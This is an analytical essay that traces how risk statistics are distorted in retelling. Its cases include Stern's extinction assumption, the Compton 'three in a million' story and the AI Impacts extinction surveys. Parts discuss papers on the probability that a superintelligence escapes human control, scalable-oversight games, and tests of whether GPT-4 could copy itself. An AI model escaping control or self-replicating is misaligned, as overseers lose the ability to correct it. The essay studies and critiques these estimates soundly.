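Meyer put an American's chance of dying in a car crash at 1 in 9,395 a year and 1 in 120 over a lifetime. The two figures agree if a lifetime is about 78 years, since 9,395 ÷ 120 is 78.3. Setting them beside a constant extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year gives these results:

| Period | Death in a car crash | Extinction at 0.1 percent a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
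| One year | 0.0106% | 0.1% | 9.4 |
| A lifetime of 78 years | 0.83% | 7.5% | 9.0 |
| A lifetime for the crash, a century for extinction | 0.83% | 9.5% | 11.4 |

So "more than five times" is true on these figures but oddly low, probably because the report's "typical person" could live anywhere. Worldwide, about 1.25 million of some 7.3 billion people were dying on the roads each year, or roughly 1 in 5,800, which gives a ratio of just under six. Meyer changed the typical person to "the average American" and supplied American crash figures, but kept the "five times". Sandman rounded the yearly crash risk to 0.01 percent and called the ratio exactly ten.

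Geier made more mistakes. He converted 1 in 120 to 1.2 percent, when it is 0.83 percent, and then compared this lifetime risk with the extinction risk for a whole century. He also wrote that the 0.1 percent, "annualized", comes to 9.5 percent, but annualizing means converting to a yearly figure, and he was converting from one. These mistakes don't change which risk is larger, and they partly cancel, since overstating the crash risk lowers the ratio between the two to about eight.

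The extinction figure in all these calculations comes from an economist's choice of δ rather than from a count of deaths, as the crash figure does, and recalculating can't fix that weakness.

### The correction

The first known objection appeared within days on the blogging site Tumblr. The writer, a mathematician according to Cook, called the Future of Humanity Institute "very confused re: the future of humanity". By Sandman's summary, the writer pointed out that Stern had assumed the 0.1 percent for a modelling exercise, in a philosophical discussion of how to count effects on future generations.

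The Global Priorities Project responded with a list of errata that linked to the Tumblr post. It conceded that the number was a modelling assumption and that it should have been clearer. It agreed with the post's writer about how the distortion had happened, but not about whether it had a motive or was an accident. The Project also persuaded The Atlantic to change Meyer's text and add a note at the top. Sandman, who had no part in the dispute, thought the Project had done as much as anyone could reasonably expect.

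The Atlantic's note introduced a new mistake by describing the assumption as "the .01 chance of human extinction per year". That is 1 percent, ten times Stern's figure of .001. Sandman noticed this and let it pass with "But no matter". The error is important for anyone who uses the note as a source, because a risk of 1 percent a year comes to about 63 percent over a century.

The correction reached fewer places than the claim. Faye Flam of Bloomberg News asked Sandman about the controversy on 4 May, the day *Fortune* published its version. She wrote an article on it, but on 17 May her editors decided not to run it because the Atlantic article no longer interested their readers much. In 2026, *Fortune*'s page still carried Geier's text without a correction. One blog's copy of Meyer's article still has the sentence saying that Stern "estimated" the risk, and another blog's copy still has the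 statistic about the average American. The Global Challenges Foundation's page for the report mentions no correction, so readers would have to look for one in the report itself.

Largely the same group seems to have changed its practice a year later, in the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017). The executive summary makes the old argument without numbers, saying that such disasters are improbable in any one year, "but small probabilities accumulate". Where the report does give probabilities, for extreme warming, it adds that these are "of course highly uncertain".

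People who know what Stern's number was for also repeat it. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, correctly explains that economists discount the future because humanity might die out. It then states that the Stern Review "estimated the probability at 0.1% per year", though the Review had assumed that figure, and works out the chance of surviving 10,000 years. Other figures have replaced Stern's elsewhere. For example, an Australian minister's lecture on the economics of extinction, published by the Australian Treasury (2026), quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of 1 in 6 for the coming century.

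### Does the argument need the number?

Modelling figures often come to be treated as estimates in this way, according to Sandman, who gives an example from public health. In 2004 Marty Meltzer, a health economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), ran assumptions about a fairly mild influenza pandemic through a program called FluAid and got a range of 2 to 7.4 million deaths. News organizations widely reported this range as the number of deaths the CDC "predicted" from a bird flu pandemic.

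Meltzer's range was the output of a model, so a critic could examine his inputs and ask whether the deaths followed from them. Stern's 0.1 percent a year was an input, and nothing in his calculation tested it. The 9.5 percent risk per century that journalists reported is the same assumption compounded over a hundred years, but they may have thought it more scientific than the yearly figure because someone had calculated it.

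Sandman nevertheless defended the report's wider point. People wear seat belts even though they know they probably won't crash, so they should also be willing to take precautions against unlikely global disasters. The argument holds as long as the risk isn't trivial, and Sandman thought most people sense that without a calculation. He had a different complaint, that the report and Meyer's article used statistics to persuade people at all. In his experience, people take a risk seriously when it upsets them, and better figures make little difference.

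He is right that there is still a case for some precaution. The case for a particular amount is weaker, and the comparison with car crashes no longer holds. If the real risk of extinction were 1 in 100,000 a year, which nobody has the data to rule out, an American would be more than ten times as likely to die in a crash.

There is a little historical evidence about smaller catastrophes. According to Meyer, experts can confirm only two events in the past two thousand years that killed more than a tenth of humanity: the plague of Justinian in the 540s and the Black Death in the 1340s. Two in 2,000 years is, by coincidence, 0.1 percent a year. If each killed a tenth of the people alive, an average person's chance of dying in such an event was about 1 in 10,000 a year, close to an American's chance of dying in a car crash. Two plagues are far too few to establish a rate, and both struck before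 modern medicine and nuclear weapons. Most people also survived them, so the 0.1 percent can't be used as a probability of extinction.

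## The "three in a million" chance of igniting the atmosphere

Stern explained why he chose 0.1 percent, but no such explanation exists for the claim that the builders of the first atomic bomb put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. The number comes from a 1959 magazine article, published fourteen years after the bomb's first test, and the physicists' own report on the danger gives no probability. Some people who worry about AI nevertheless cite the calculation as an example for AI companies to follow, and the number now appears with three different values.

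### The worry and the calculation

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer was discussing bomb designs with a small group of physicists. One of them, Edward Teller, wanted to use the heat of a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, to make light nuclei fuse and release more energy. But the same heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If each fusion released enough energy to cause others, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, who was on holiday there. Philip Ball tells the story in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023), but wrongly dates the trip to July 1943.

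Hans Bethe, who had worked out how fusion powers the sun, thought the trip was unnecessary. "I didn't believe it from the first minute", he said in 1982. He had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

The fullest surviving treatment is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dated August 1946 and secret until 1973. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at great speed, which requires extremely hot air. Fusion then heats the air further. But hot air also loses energy, because its electrons give off radiation when nuclei deflect them, and the radiation escapes. A reaction can sustain itself only if it gains energy faster than it loses it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore calculated, for a range of temperatures:

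safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

They chose assumptions that made ignition look easier than it was, a policy they described as "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". For example, they assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that collided hard enough would fuse, and that every fusion would release as much energy as the most energetic reaction they thought likely.

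Even so, the air would lose more energy than it gained from fusion at every temperature. The ratio of loss to gain, called the safety factor, was in the thousands at lower temperatures and fell to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. A fission bomb reaches only millions of degrees. Heating enough air to 100 billion would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and even then the air would lose further energy through Compton scattering, an exchange of energy between electrons and light that Arthur Compton discovered.

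A safety factor of 1.6 measures how large an error in the calculation would have to be for the danger to be real, but not how probable such an error is. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller expressed their remaining doubt in words. They thought it "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but acknowledged a distant possibility that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep going, and they called for further work.

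Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood did some of that work in 1979 at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. They also calculated that if the oceans held twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they do, a bomb of 20 million megatons could ignite them.

### Pearl Buck's article

The number first appeared in *The Bomb—The End of the World?*, which the novelist Pearl Buck wrote for *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, after interviewing Compton. In Buck's account, Compton decided that the project should go ahead only if the chance of the bomb vaporizing the earth was below about three in a million. The calculations gave a figure "slightly less" than this threshold, and work continued. Buck gave no separate number for the result.

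If the account is accurate, a calculation about nitrogen happened to come out just below a limit that Compton had already chosen. The account is also hard to reconcile with something else Compton told Buck, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance of ending humanity. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton may have regarded that as practically no chance, but he would still have been accepting some chance of ending humanity.

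After the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley repeated the story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, Bethe wrote to the magazine that "this claim is nonsense" and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He thought Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton. In a 1991 interview quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, Bethe credited Konopinski with "one or two very good papers" that had settled the question. The project's official historian, David Hawkins, had written in 1947 that "science and common sense" ruled out ignition.

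Ball goes further in Nautilus and wonders how much of Buck's interview took place, because many of her quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The overlap is a reason to distrust the article as independent evidence, but it doesn't show that Buck invented anything. Compton may have repeated phrases he had used before, or Buck may have taken the wording from his book.

Bethe led the theorists at Los Alamos, so he was in a good position to know, but he couldn't have known every limit that Compton set privately. Compton may well have had three in a million in mind. Buck's account of the result is weaker, because Bethe denied that the theorists had dealt in probabilities and the 1946 report contains none.

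### The Compton constant

In April 2025 the physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) named a measure of AI risk after Compton. Their paper, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will escape human control. They wanted better estimates of it to inform policy.

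They also considered what happens if people face this risk repeatedly. Let p be the Compton constant, and suppose that a new test of control comes at regular intervals of length τ (tau), with any failure permanent. The probability that people still have control after time t is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

If p is 10 percent, the chance of still having control falls below one half at the seventh test. The word "constant" is a little misleading, because the probability would depend on the system and on how its developers controlled it. Engels and colleagues also suggested that good policy could make the tests less frequent.

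They noted how widely others disagreed about the constant and gave no value of their own. By their account, the computing pioneer Alan Turing and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton thought the probability high enough to make loss of control the default outcome. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put it at 10 to 20 percent, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun thought it negligible.

They named the constant after what they correctly call "the apocryphal story" of Compton and his colleagues estimating the probability of ignition. But their next sentence states that "Compton's estimate" made him support the test, as if the estimate had existed. They also turned the threshold of three in a million into an estimate and made it ten times too large, writing "less than 3 × 10⁻⁵". In the first version of the paper, the formula for P(t) had a stray minus sign that would give probabilities above one. They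 corrected the sign in a later version but left the 3 × 10⁻⁵.

### Ninety percent and one in three million

The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) left out the word "apocryphal" and reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million. Three in a million is the same as one in 333,333, so the newspaper's figure is nine times smaller.

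The Guardian also wrote that Tegmark "had carried out calculations akin to those" of Compton and had found a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, which made the figure sound like a product of physics. The paper contains no such estimate. In one of its simulated contests, the overseers succeeded just under 10 percent of the time, which may be where the 90 came from, but Engels and colleagues called their games simplified and left estimating p to future work with more realistic ones. The Guardian's figure also describes a different event from the Compton constant, which is the probability that AI escapes control. An AI might "pose an existential threat" without ever escaping control.

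The Ukrainian site dev.ua repeated both numbers and reported Tegmark as saying that "there is a 90% chance", without mentioning at that point that he had supposedly calculated it.

In the blog post *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI*, the physicist Mano Singham pointed out the newspaper's mistake and warned that parts of Buck's story were apocryphal. But he wrongly said that Tegmark's paper had the correct figure. He also recalled the film's Oppenheimer telling General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, that Compton's calculations put the chance below three in a million. In the film, Oppenheimer says that the chances are "near zero".

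| Version | Figure | Role of the figure | Size compared with Buck's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buck's article | 3 in 1 million | Limit that Compton would accept | Same |
| Engels and colleagues | 3 in 100,000 | Upper bound on Compton's estimate | 10 times larger |
| The Guardian, dev.ua | 1 in 3 million | Upper bound on Compton's estimate | 9 times smaller |

The largest of these figures is 90 times the smallest. The mistakes probably lasted because nobody was using the number to decide anything, and any very small probability suits a story about careful scientists.

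### Incompatible accounts of the same test

Others in AI policy tell the story of Trinity, the project's first test, differently. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reproduces a version by Jason Matheny, then its director. In his telling, Enrico Fermi "by one account" put the chance of ignition as high as 10 percent, and physicists did not do the calculations that ruled it out until after the test. Matheny concluded that people should assess emerging technologies, such as AI used in missile warning, before deploying them.

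The claim about timing may come from the 1946 date of the surviving report, but Teller's letters contradict it. In October 1945 he told Fermi that the risks had been greater at Trinity because "our conclusions were based at that time on longer extrapolations from known facts". So the physicists had reached conclusions before the test. Konopinski and Teller also apparently wrote an unpublished report on the subject in 1943. Fermi reportedly took bets before the explosion on whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world, and the people around him took this as a joke.

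In 2026 Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, used the story without any number. Commenting on the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, Zhao feared that competition with China would push AI developers into excessive risks, just as the Manhattan Project had tested the bomb despite fearing it might "ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere". The worry was about nitrogen fusing, not oxygen burning. More importantly, the theorists had concluded before the test that the danger wasn't real. Some unease remained. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, wrote that when the flash lasted longer than he expected, he briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

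Tegmark wants AI companies to imitate the Manhattan Project because it calculated the risk first. Matheny believes the project didn't do this, and wants people to do better. Zhao thinks it knowingly gambled. These accounts can't all be true, yet each is used to support a plea for caution, and each plea would be just as reasonable without the Trinity example.

### A probability or a physical argument

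Tegmark was right to tell The Guardian that "it's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". A company that intends to build something it might not be able to control should state how large it thinks the risk is and explain why. He also hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for international safety rules. But it is a mistake to cite 1945 as a precedent for calculating a percentage.

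The physicists argued that the reaction couldn't sustain itself even on assumptions that favoured it. Their work did involve chance because, as Singham pointed out to a commenter, nuclei that collide too slowly to overcome their repulsion still have some probability of fusing. But a volume of air contains so many nuclei that these chances average out to a predictable rate of fusion, not a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. The 1946 report already includes this fusion in its energy gains.

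Bethe's reply that ignition was not a matter of probabilities is correct about the air and too strong about what anyone knew in 1945. An argument can contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about very small risks in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If q is the probability that a safety argument is flawed, then

total risk = (1 − q) × risk if the argument is sound + q × risk if it is flawed

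Suppose the first risk is zero, q is 3 in 1,000, and the risk if the argument is flawed is 1 in 1,000. The total is then three in a million. These inputs are invented, and equally defensible ones would give a total a hundred times larger or smaller. Compton could have reached his figure this way, but it would have been a personal probability, subject to the wider dispute over whether such numbers are worth stating.

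AI developers would also find the physicists' method hard to copy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew how fast hot air loses energy, and could overestimate how fast it gains energy without changing their conclusion. A commenter on Singham's post asked what a comparable calculation about AI would measure. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and asked for further research, much as the 1946 report did. But OpenAI was relying on what one model had failed to do in tests, and had no equivalent of the safety factor to show how far the model was from succeeding.

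A closer imitation would be to name a specific way a system could escape control, assume the system is more capable and more hostile than anyone believes, and show that it would still fail to escape. A developer could do this for a weak model that lacks some ability essential to escaping. Nobody knows how to set the pessimistic assumptions for a superintelligence, because nobody knows the limits of what it could do.

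The introduction to Tegmark's own paper has better precedents for a numerical limit than Compton's. Engels and colleagues cite American standards of fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for civil aircraft, and less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a nuclear reactor's core. Regulators can check the first against accident records. To estimate the second, engineers can combine measured failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, but they still have to judge whether they have thought of every way a reactor can fail.

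## "Half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of extinction"

In spring 2023, several prominent speakers and writers told the public that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing human extinction. Unlike Compton's three in a million, for which nobody has found a calculation, this claim came from a real survey. Its organizers had published the questions, results and response rate, and anyone can download the data. The claim still changed as people repeated it, and one popular rebuttal contains a statistical mistake.

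### Three questions about catastrophe

AI Impacts, a research group, ran the survey between June and August 2022. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some partial, a response rate of 17 percent. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of the questions.

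Three of the questions were about catastrophe. For the broadest, respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

AI Impacts gave the other two questions to separate random groups. Both asked respondents what probability they put on "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but one named the cause as "future AI advances" and the other as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), a later paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the number of answers to each question.

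| Question in 2022 | Answers | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run outcome is "extremely bad" | 559 | 5% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 149 | 5% |
| Loss of control over AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 162 | 10% |

The last two medians (the middle answers) are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be due to chance, since different people answered each question, or to a known tendency to find a more specific story more likely. Rounding also exaggerates the difference. Most people answer such questions with round numbers, so if slightly under half of a group say 10 percent or more, the median may be 5, and a few more such answers will move it to 10.

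On the broadest question, 48 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10 percent, and 25 percent gave it zero. The median probability was 10 percent for an extremely good outcome and 5 percent for an extremely bad one.

### Planes and asteroids

The claim became popular through *The A.I. Dilemma*, a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology. According to the transcript published by The Singju Post, they said that half of all AI researchers see "a 10% or greater chance that humans go extinct" through failing to control AI. They compared this to boarding a plane after half of its engineers had warned of a 10 percent chance that everyone on board would die.

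The *New York Times* essay *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) opened with the same plane analogy and described the people surveyed as "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". But only 162 people had answered the question whose median answer was 10 percent, and AI Impacts had chosen them because they had published at a conference, regardless of where they worked.

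A month later, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) asked readers of *Time* to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. He then wrote, twice, that half of AI researchers give AI such a chance. Unlike Harris and Raskin, he didn't mention loss of control, so his claim is closest to the survey question about AI advances in general. The median answer to that question was 5 percent, so fewer than half of the 149 answers were 10 percent or more. Tegmark linked to AI Impacts' own page, which gives the exact questions.

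Later retellings moved further from the survey. Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* (2023) describes the respondents as researchers whom Harris and Raskin "spoke to". An online bibliography's abstract of Tegmark's essay leaves out the survey and states that half of AI researchers "acknowledge" the probability, a verb people normally use for admitting that something is true.

These versions lost three qualifications:

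- Respondents became researchers. The 17 percent who replied may or may not think like the 83 percent who didn't.
- Extinction or disempowerment became extinction. People who had permanently lost control of their future might still be alive, whereas nobody survives the plane crash. AI Impacts didn't ask about the two outcomes separately, so nobody can tell how much of the 10 percent was for extinction.
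- One wording became the result. Harris and Raskin used the only one of the three questions with a median of 10 percent.

AI Impacts itself had started to drop the second qualification. Katja Grace, who led the survey, described the two new questions as "about human extinction explicitly" in her announcement of the results, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022). The word "disempowerment" appeared only in the footnotes.

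The presenter Lester Holt gave a more careful version in an NBC interview, transcribed in the forum post *Video Link*. He said that nearly half of the researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This matches the 48 percent on the broadest question, but Holt also left out the response rate. Raskin then made the plane comparison.

The comparison with a plane is also weak because aircraft engineers know their design and can consult records of earlier crashes, while the survey asked about machines that nobody had built. Mathias Sundin, a writer for Warp News, compared the survey to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. This is a good reason to distrust the number, but not a reason to feel safe, since passengers would hardly be more willing to board a plane if they learned that its engineers had no design and no crash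 records.

### The "4 percent response rate"

Sundin's main objection in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* was that only 162 of the 4,271 people contacted had answered the question about loss of control. Sundin called this a response rate of 4 percent.

That calculation counts people as refusing a question they never saw. Suppose a pollster reaches 1,000 people and tosses a coin to decide whether to ask each one about taxes or schools. About 500 will answer each question, but nobody has refused, and each half still represents the full 1,000. The smaller number only makes the result less precise. With 162 answers, the margin of error on a 50 percent share is about 8 percentage points in either direction.

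According to Grace and colleagues, 536 of the 738 respondents in 2022 finished the survey, and the extinction questions came near the end. Those 536 people were about 12.5 percent of everyone contacted, which is a fairer response rate than 4 or 17 percent. If everyone who stopped early would have put the chance of extinction below 10 percent, the share of respondents putting it at 10 percent or more would have been about 36 percent instead of half.

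Grace answered the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She drew mostly on a larger survey from October 2023, for which AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors who had published in six venues and 2,778 (15 percent) replied. This time 95 percent of respondents reached the end, and on average 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it, so few can have left because the extinction questions annoyed them.

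Grace offered several reasons to think that the 85 percent who never took part would not have changed the results much. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. Only about 10 percent of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so there can't have been many committed campaigners among them. Among respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5 percent.

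The last result is the most persuasive, because people who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to join a survey to publicize it. But it supports only the 5 percent median, and Grace did not report how many in this group gave 10 percent or more. It also doesn't show what people who ignored the email thought. There is even less evidence for 2022. In a forum discussion of the results, *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), the survey's co-author Zach Stein-Perlman wrote, "I don't think we have data on selection bias".

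For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The share of respondents who worked in industry was 61 percent of the share among non-respondents, and for women the figure was 66 percent. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply. This fits a guess by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, that such surveys attract junior people with less email to answer. However, seniority made little difference to how respondents judged the risk.

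At least one researcher refused to take the survey because of his opinions. Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he read the 2023 questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". That year, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. If all of them had stayed and answered the loss-of-control question with a probability below 10 percent, the share of respondents giving at least 10 percent would have dropped from 51 to about 43 percent. That is the most they could have lowered it, but there is no similar limit for people who deleted the invitation unopened.

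Two of the critical headlines went further than the evidence. Scientific American used the word "Exaggerates" in its headline, but its subheading said only that the survey "may have been biased". Sundin's headline denied that half of AI researchers hold the view, but doubts about who responded to the survey can't show what the researchers who didn't respond believe.

### The larger survey of 2023

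In 2023 AI Impacts repeated the earlier questions and added a version with a deadline.

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Gave at least 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run outcome is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 41% |
| Loss of control over AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 51% |

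About half of respondents again gave a chance of 10 percent or more on the question that Harris and Raskin had relied on, this time with four times as many answers and far fewer people dropping out. So neither the small number of answers in 2022 nor the dropouts had caused the earlier result. But on the broadest question the share fell from 48 to 38 percent, and "half" now describes only the highest of four results.

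The table also helps explain the puzzle from 2022. The shares for AI advances and for loss of control were 47 and 51 percent, only four points apart. But the first is below half and the second above, so the median answer was again 5 percent for the first question and 10 percent for the second.

Even Grace and colleagues worded the threshold inconsistently. Their abstract gives the shares of respondents who put the chance at "at least" 10 percent, but a later passage gives the same shares for "greater than 10%". The abstract must be right, because if 51 percent had answered above 10, the median would have been above 10 too.

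Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* (Zeff, 2024) reported that leading scientists put the chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity at 5 percent, but the median for loss of control was 10 percent. The headline also presented the median of a wide range of opinions as the researchers' joint conclusion. A median is not a shared estimate, and neither is the 10 to 20 percent that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributes to Geoffrey Hinton alone.

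In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. A reader who hears only about extinction could easily miss that many researchers think AI will probably turn out well but might end in disaster.

Other surveys have produced lower numbers. Grace and colleagues report that a 2019 survey of authors from the same two conferences as the 2022 survey found a median of 2 percent for an extremely bad outcome. They also cite a 2022 forecasting exercise in which the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 2 percent among experts on nuclear and biological risks. Those estimates should be lower than answers about extinction or disempowerment at any time, because they cover only extinction by 2100.

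The paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys appeared in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. The same month, Grace described the results of a 2024 survey as "coming soon". The front page of AI Impacts' blog still did not list them in January 2026.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

All of AI Impacts' questions about extinction asked for a percentage. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, found in 2023 that this choice could matter enormously. It surveyed college graduates about the chance of human extinction by 2100. When it asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. When it asked for a chance of "1 in X" and gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. Since 5 percent is 1 in 20, the first answer is

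15,000,000 ÷ 20 = 750,000

times as large as the second.

The institute changed the answer format and the examples together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Both probably contributed. People who see a box for a percentage tend to think of whole numbers from 0 to 100, and few would think of typing 0.000007. People who have just read about lightning already have a very small number in mind, and with "1 in X" they can make the risk smaller by adding zeros. It isn't obvious that either answer reflects what people believe, since many may have had no number in mind before being asked.

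In the AI Impacts reply, Grace doubted that this undermines her surveys. She argued that someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would round it to 0 or 1 percent, and that it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5. Many respondents also gave 10 percent or more, and those answers can't all be failed attempts to express a tiny probability. Researchers who had thought most about the subject gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. Grace added that, as far as she knew, the effect had been observed only once.

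The first of these arguments is weaker than it looks, because the college graduates' median was also 5 percent, although similar people gave tiny probabilities in the other format. Grace's argument that AI researchers are more used to numbers is stronger. AI Impacts could easily test the effect of the format directly by asking a random part of its next sample to answer as "1 in X", with and without examples. Until somebody does this, we know that the results hold up when the wording changes, but not whether they hold up when the format does.

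AI Impacts has found that wording greatly affects answers on a different subject. In 2023 it asked some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the gap of nearly 70 years surprised Grace and colleagues. They suggest that the questions leading up to each version may have contributed, and warn that experts on AI are not necessarily good at forecasting it.

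### A share of votes reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute later had trouble with one of its own survey questions. In June 2025 it launched a panel of experts who regularly answer questions about AI. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's report on the first three rounds. That November, the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and develop new cures for cancer on its own.

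The institute had described three scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. This kind of question is practical because the institute can hold the vote in 2030 and reward the people who predicted it best. But the experts' answers were predicted shares of a vote, not probabilities of rapid progress. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote, for example, may be almost certain that the candidate will win the election.

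An expert's expected share of votes for the rapid scenario would be

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where p is the probability of rapid progress, a is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b is the share that would choose it anyway if it didn't. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is only 10 percent likely, but expects disagreement about what counts as rapid, with a at 95 percent and b at 15 percent. The expected share is then 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.23, or 23 percent. The two numbers are equal only in special cases, such as when the whole panel would recognize rapid progress if it came and nobody would see it otherwise.

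A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum raised this problem on 20 November 2025. They had already complained that the announcement left out the words "best matching", which matter because experts had to pick one of three scenarios even if none fitted well. One of the report's authors agreed to restore those words but at first defended presenting the results as probabilities. After another forum member took up the argument, the institute reworded both the report and its forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (LEAP is the panel's abbreviation), by 2 December. In the new wording, the average expert thinks that "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the rapid scenario is the closest match.

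The critics succeeded quickly because they could read the exact question in the report, comment under the announcement and get an answer from an author. But as with Stern's 0.1 percent, the correction didn't reach everyone who had used the old version. In a December blog post, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still wrote that the average expert sees "only a 23% chance" of rapid progress.

### The claim in one sentence

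An accurate short version of the AI Impacts result should use the 2023 survey, which is larger and lost fewer people along the way. It has to mention that these are the opinions of those who answered, keep the alternative to extinction, and give the range across wordings instead of the highest figure. Leaving out the broadest question, which told people to assume that human-level machines will exist, makes this easier, because the other three all name the same outcome. The result fits into one sentence:

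In a 2023 survey, 41 to 51 percent of the AI researchers who answered, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

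## Personal probabilities and rough sums quoted as estimates of risk

AI Impacts could at least report how many researchers answered each of its questions, but other often repeated numbers about AI come from one person's judgment, or from several of that person's judgments multiplied together. They include the claim that a dollar given to AI safety work saves eight lives, and the one-in-ten risk from AI that Toby Ord gave in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The people who produced these numbers warned against relying on them too heavily.

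### Eight lives per dollar

Anna Salamon worked for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies how to keep advanced AI from destroying humanity. At the 2009 Singularity Summit she gave a talk subtitled "A back-of-the-envelope calculation". She wanted people to write down rough estimates before making big decisions, and used AI as an example.

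Salamon multiplied four personal probabilities:

- 80 percent that somebody eventually builds advanced AI
- 80 percent that it kills everyone if nobody has made it safe
- about 37 percent that people do manage to make it safe (the value that her total implies)
- 30 percent that current work is the reason they manage

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.37 × 0.3 ≈ 0.07

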